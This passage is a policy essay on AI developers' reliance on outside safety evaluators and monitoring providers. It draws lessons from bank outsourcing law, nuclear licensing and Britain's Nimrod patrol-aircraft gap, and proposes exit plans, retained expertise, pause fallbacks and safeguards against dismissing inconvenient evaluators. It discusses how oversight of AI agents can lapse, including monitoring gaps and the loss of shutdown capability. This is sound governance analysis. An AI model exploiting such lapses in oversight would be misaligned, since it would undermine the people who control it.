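For each extra provider, the developer has to pay for another set-up and find staff to answer another team's questions. Testers already share a limited connection to the model, so adding one may leave each with less time to use it, unless the developer provides more capacity. Extra evaluators also make a leak more likely. If each has a 2% chance a year of leaking something important, the chance that at least one of three will do so is nearly 6%. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which grew out of a series of workshops, proposes an Access–Risk Matrix for weighing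 such risks. A developer could use one to decide how much access a second evaluator needs.

Small evaluators may also need regular work to survive. If every developer gives 95% of its testing to the market leader and 5% to the same small rival, the rival probably won't be able to take over when the leader fails. Developers would get more protection by giving the rival one complete kind of test, so that it has to keep the people and equipment needed for that test.

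### Oversight of critical providers in finance

Every developer benefits from a working alternative to the market leader, so each has too little reason to pay for one, as with shared defence. Banks have the same problem with cloud computing, and regulators have responded by supervising some cloud providers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European supervisors designate a technology provider as critical. They consider how much harm its failure would do to the financial system, how many important institutions depend on it and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they named 19 providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to suspend their use of a provider, although this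 threat is weak when the banks have no alternative. Banks must also assess concentration risk before they sign important contracts, and keep exit plans.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which providers are critical, and the financial regulators set rules for them. A designated provider has to test whether it could keep its services running through a severe disruption. It must also report serious incidents to the regulators and to the financial firms it serves.

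Neither regime covers an AI developer's reliance on its evaluators, but the reporting duty would suit evaluators well. Under a similar rule, Irregular would have had to tell a public body in July how many developers the fault had affected, regardless of what those developers later published. The full set of duties would be harder to transfer, because an evaluator with thirty employees can't pay for a department to deal with supervisors as easily as Amazon can. If the cost drove small evaluators out of business, the rules would increase the concentration they were meant to control. A regulator could avoid this by asking every evaluator to report serious failures and inspecting only the few that several developers could not quickly replace.

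## Keeping responsibility, skill and a way to take the function back

Clients keep their duties even when their provider is closely supervised. Under Article 28 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a bank that runs its payments on another company's cloud remains "fully responsible" at all times for obeying financial law. If the cloud fails and customers can't reach their money, the bank has to answer to its supervisor, whatever its contract says about who pays.

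The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes guidelines for banks and their supervisors, has applied the same principle to outsourcing in general since 2019. A bank may outsource tasks but must not become an "empty shell" without the substance it needs to keep its licence. The EBA published new guidelines in September 2026 that keep this rule, according to *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Dillon Eustace. The new guidelines cover most services that banks regularly buy from outside, except the technology services that DORA covers. Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) reports that they had no start date by late November.

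An AI developer's safety team could also lose the skills to do its own work. It might still have a budget, a head of biosecurity and a long policy document, but nobody who could run a biology test.

### What banks must have in place

Both sets of rules are strictest for critical or important functions, meaning those whose disruption would materially impair the firm's performance. The requirements below come from the text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and on Springlex. The last column gives a suggested version for AI developers.

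| Duty | What a bank must do | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Register | List every contract for technology services and mark those that support critical functions | List every outside test, monitor and dataset, and mark those that nobody inside could replace |
| Audit rights | Secure unrestricted rights for itself and its supervisor to inspect the provider | Secure the right to see the provider's scoring rules and repeat a sample of its work |
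| Exit plan | Write, test and regularly review a plan for moving the work elsewhere or in-house without disruption | Run the tests for one release without the provider |
| Transition period | Make the provider continue while the bank moves the work | Make the evaluator finish the current model and hand over its records |

The provider must also warn the bank of anything that could seriously affect the service. If an incident occurs, the provider must help for free or at a price agreed in advance, so it can't use the incident to demand a higher price.

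Banks have found these duties hard to carry out. Ireland's central bank has had guidance on outsourcing since 2021, yet Dillon Eustace reports that it still repeatedly finds inadequate exit planning. DORA's preamble says financial firms often struggle to enforce audit rights even when their contracts include them. A small bank has little bargaining power with Amazon, whereas a frontier AI developer is much larger than most of its evaluators and could probably get almost any clause it wanted. But a nonprofit evaluator that has run out of money can't keep working through a transition period, even if its contract requires one.

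### The intelligent customer

Nuclear power companies hire contractors for much of their specialised work. The industry expects the licence holder to be an "intelligent customer", meaning that it knows what work it needs, can specify and supervise that work, and can judge the result. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation covers this in its guide *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024).

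The British Ministry of Defence failed to be an intelligent customer when it bought a safety review of the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force plane used to search for submarines. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the review less than two years earlier. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the review had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but the ministry had accepted the review as complete. The ministry had also hired a second company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly.

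Someone who understood aircraft and read the review carefully could have seen that most of the hazards were unresolved, even if the ministry couldn't have written the review itself. Similarly, a developer's biologist may be unable to design a study of biological uplift but still notice that 20 participants are too few. A developer could check whether it still has the staff to be an intelligent customer by giving them an evaluator's report with a serious mistake planted in it and seeing whether anyone notices.

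### Exposed time

A client that can judge a provider's work may still be unable to replace it quickly. Its exposed time is how long it would go without a function that it cannot safely do without:

exposed time = rebuild time − notice period − time the client can safely manage without the function

Exposed time is the time a developer would need to rebuild a function, minus the provider's notice period and the time the developer can safely manage without the function. If the result is negative, the exposed time is zero. Suppose a developer would need 9 months to rebuild its biology testing, its evaluator must give 3 months' notice, and the developer can safely manage for 1 month without new tests. The exposed time is 9 − 3 − 1 = 5 months. If the developer keeps a small team that could rebuild the testing in 4 months, the exposed time is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 months.

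If the small team costs $1.5 million a year and there is a 5% chance each year of losing the evaluator, the team prevents an average of a quarter of an exposed month per year, so it is worth paying for if an exposed month costs more than $6 million. A month's delay to a major release could easily cost a frontier developer more than that, and a dangerous release could cost far more.

The notice period is the least reliable part of the calculation. A bankrupt provider may give no notice, and the United States gave none when it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Without notice, the developer with the small team is exposed for 3 months and the developer without one for 8. A developer would have to be able to rebuild within a month to avoid any exposure, which probably means continuing to run some of the tests itself or having a second evaluator ready.

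While its agents are running, a client may not be able to go safely without monitoring for more than a moment. With the small team, the developer would then be exposed for 1 month even with full notice, unless it switched the agents off.

Rebuild times are also easy to underestimate, because the people who estimate them have usually never done a rebuild. If a practice run shows that the small team needs 7 months rather than 4, the developer faces 3 months of exposure it had not planned for. This is a good reason to copy the rule in finance that firms must test their exit plans.

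### Ten years without patrol aircraft

Britain learned how long it can take to rebuild a capability after it gave up the Nimrod. The Royal Air Force retired its last Nimrods of the old type in March 2010. The rebuilt version, ordered in 1996, was years late, and the government cancelled it that October and had the airframes broken up. Britain had already spent about £3.4 billion on it, and the government expected the cancellation to save about £2 billion over ten years.

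Britain now had no aircraft designed to search large areas of ocean for submarines. It used ships, helicopters and other planes for part of the work and relied on its allies for the rest. When someone reported a possible submarine periscope off western Scotland in late 2014, the United States, Canada and France sent patrol aircraft to help search. Those waters matter a great deal to Britain because the submarines that carry its nuclear weapons sail from a base near Glasgow.

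The allies sent aircraft, so the reliance was credible to that extent. But Britain had to ask for aircraft that its allies also needed elsewhere, and if they had refused, it would have had no replacement for years. In November 2015 the government decided to buy nine Boeing P-8A Poseidons, which it estimated would cost £3 billion over ten years. The first arrived in Scotland in February 2020, and the fleet began limited operations that April.

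The gap lasted just over ten years. For more than half of that time, the government had not decided to rebuild. Rebuilding took about four years and five months, so an earlier decision would have shortened the gap more than faster delivery could have.

Britain kept some of its maritime patrol specialists in practice through a programme called Seedcorn, which sent about 30 of them to fly with the forces of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They flew on aircraft including the Poseidon, and later helped to train and lead the first British Poseidon crews.

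It is hard to say how much time Seedcorn saved, because aircraft can be bought while crews are being trained, and the slower of the two determines the rebuild time. If training experienced crews from nothing would have taken seven years, Seedcorn saved more than two and a half years. If it would have taken three, Seedcorn saved no time, though without it the first crews would have been less experienced. The programme was cheap insurance either way. Even at £150,000 a year per person, 30 people for nine years would have cost about £40 million, less than 2% of the planned cost of the Poseidons.

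Britain may well have been right to cancel the new Nimrod, since the aircraft had serious technical problems, but cancelling it without a plan to replace it was more questionable. The £2 billion saving also looks much smaller beside the £3 billion Britain later committed to the Poseidons, although that money bought newer aircraft.

### The price of replacing the United States

European countries would have much more to rebuild if they lost American protection altogether. Two estimates from 2025 differ widely because they answer different questions.

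The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, estimated that replacing the main American conventional forces assigned to Europe's defence, including about 128,000 troops, would cost roughly $1 trillion. That covers buying the equipment and running it for 25 years, an average of $40 billion a year.

The research institutes Bruegel and Kiel estimated that, to deter Russia without American help, Europe would need about 300,000 more troops and, in the short term, about €250 billion more a year. That sum is roughly six times the yearly average of the other estimate. It covers making up for years of low European spending as well as replacing American forces, and would bring defence spending to about 3.5% of GDP, close to what NATO members have since promised for 2035. Neither estimate includes replacing American nuclear weapons.

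To estimate what it would cost to stop relying on a provider, a client has to decide whether it wants to copy what the provider does now or to be safe without it. An AI developer that copied its evaluator's tests might also need better security and more monitoring, because it had relied on the evaluator's advice for both.

Europe would also remain exposed for years even if it had the money, because new satellites and air-defence systems take years to build and an officer needs decades of experience to command a large multinational force. Retained staff are valuable partly because a client can't buy their experience quickly.

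### Internal audit at an AI developer

AI developers could keep part of this knowledge in an internal audit department. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They report to its board, so they can criticise managers more freely than other employees can. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance, but it doesn't require that person to be an employee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to organise the work. The ratings in the table are the paper's judgements of how serious each problem is.

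| Who does the audits | Lack of independence | Lack of expertise | Risk to secrets | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Employees and outside specialists | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| An outside firm | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In the shared arrangement, an employee, the chief audit executive, plans the audits and brings in specialists where the company lacks expertise. The most sensitive files can stay with the internal auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example of outsiders working without all the evidence. An internal auditor who reported to the board could have checked Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist against the original records.

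The ratings are judgements and do not come from a trial. The low rating for an outside firm's lack of independence seems generous, because Gomez and colleagues themselves warn about firms that also sell consulting. Their comparison leaves out exposed time. A developer could share its audits with outsiders and still be unable to replace the one specialist who understood its training systems.

Full outsourcing doesn't have to be permanent. The British online bank Monzo went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a shared arrangement and then to a largely in-house team by 2024. That change took six years, and a developer that suddenly lost its auditor would have to move much faster.

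### What the developer has to keep

A developer should first keep detailed knowledge of its own systems, including how it trained each model, where the model is running and what has changed since the last test. An outside provider can help organise this information, but if only the provider understands it, the developer can't even explain to a replacement what needs testing.

The developer also needs access to the provider's test questions, scoring rules and past results. Without them, a new team has to start from nothing. The evaluator may reasonably refuse to share its questions, because the developer could train a model on them by accident or to get a better score. The evaluator could instead deposit them with a third party that would release them only if the evaluator stopped providing the service. Companies that depend on another firm's software already make similar arrangements for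 its source code.

The developer also needs someone who has run the tests recently. A biologist who last designed an experiment four years ago may recognise a good one but take months to design one. The developer could follow the Seedcorn example and lend two biologists to a government institute for a year to test models that are already public. The biologists would stay in practice without seeing a competitor's secrets.

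Finally, the developer's own staff need the authority and the technical means to stop a model. If only the provider's staff know how to shut down an agent safely, a developer that loses the provider can't safely pause the agent.

### Pausing as a fallback

A developer that has lost its biology evaluator can in theory avoid a period of exposure by holding back its next model, but it is less clear that it would wait while its competitors kept releasing models.

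Suppose releasing an untested model would cost either developer $80 million on average in lawsuits and lost customers, and each month of delay would cost it $60 million because customers move to its rivals. Either developer would then wait 1 month for a test, but not 2. With 3 months' notice, the developer with the small team has to wait only 1 month after its evaluator leaves, so it waits. The developer without the team would release the model untested straight away, because it would have to wait 6 months for a test, at a cost of $360 million.

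A developer's promise to pause is much more believable if it would need only a short pause. A developer that dismisses its biologists because it can "always pause" loses the people who would make the pause short enough to be realistic.

Competition makes waiting more expensive. If all the developers waited together and each month's delay cost only $10 million, even a 6-month pause would be worthwhile at $60 million. If a shared evaluator failed, all the developers that used it might have to wait, but each would gain customers by releasing first. A law requiring a finished test before any release would solve this problem, at least among the companies it covered.

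There is some reason to doubt that a company would keep a promise to pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included announcing the change publicly. The clause may be sensible, since one company's restraint achieves less when others release similar models, but it makes any promise to pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI also gave SecureBio four days to test GPT-6 Astra after agreeing to five. A company unwilling to wait one more day for an outside tester may also be unwilling to wait six months, although OpenAI had its own results in that case.

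A developer might well stop work for a few weeks after a serious, well-publicised accident. But when it loses an evaluator, nothing has visibly gone wrong and the next model may be safe, so managers will find it easier to tell themselves that the old tests are good enough.

Developers also need to decide what they would pause. If they hold back a release, employees can still use the model internally, where it could cause harm. Pausing training leaves expensive computers idle. A developer that has lost its monitoring provider may have to stop its agents altogether, which would also stop much of its research.

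A partial pause would cost less than a complete stop, so managers would be less tempted to abandon it. The article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends that companies that build on another firm's AI model decide in advance on the simplest way to continue if the supplier becomes unavailable. An AI developer could similarly keep selling its previous, tested model while holding back the new one. It could also let its agents run only during working hours, with fewer permissions and with staff watching them.

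### When leaving is too easy

The measures described so far make it easier for a developer to stop relying on a provider. But a developer that can easily do so may also ignore or dismiss an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

An evaluator's influence depends on how much it would cost the developer to dismiss it. Suppose an evaluator is about to publish a report that will delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. If the developer can replace the evaluator for $2 million before the report is published, it has a strong reason to do so. If dismissing the evaluator would cost $70 million in lost trust and further delay, the developer will probably accept the report.

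How easily a developer should be able to drop an outside evaluator depends on whom the evaluator is working for. If the developer hires a firm to add to its own tests, it should be able to leave easily, because a client that can't leave may have to accept poor work or higher prices. If the evaluator checks the developer for the public's benefit, the evaluator should be hard to dismiss. There is a similar distinction in finance. According to Legal 500, the European Banking Authority's new guidelines on suppliers don't apply to the statutory audit, the yearly check of a company's accounts by an outside auditor. The law requires companies to have that audit, so they can't take it back in-house.

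A developer can keep the skill to run its own tests and still make a public evaluator difficult to dismiss. It could appoint the evaluator for two years and agree to end the contract early only for a few specific reasons, such as a serious leak. A vague reason, such as "security concerns", could become an excuse for removing the evaluator. Legal 500 notes that suppliers to European banks already worry about this problem. A bank may end a contract if its regulator can no longer supervise it effectively, and if the bank may decide this for itself, it can perhaps leave whenever it likes.

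Developers would also find it harder to dismiss an evaluator if they had to do so publicly. When a company listed on an American stock exchange changes its auditor, it has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. AI developers could accept the same rule for embedded evaluators and let a departing evaluator publish its unfinished findings, with the usual redactions for trade secrets.

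An evaluator's threat to leave is also less effective if the developer can do the tests itself, because the developer's biologists could produce a result within months and the release could go ahead. The evaluator can keep its influence if someone other than the developer, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, requires its approval. The developer could then do the laboratory work itself, but would still need an independent evaluator to approve the release.

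An evaluator's fixed term needs to be long enough to cover several models. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, so a two-year appointment would cover about six releases, while a six-week pilot may not cover any.
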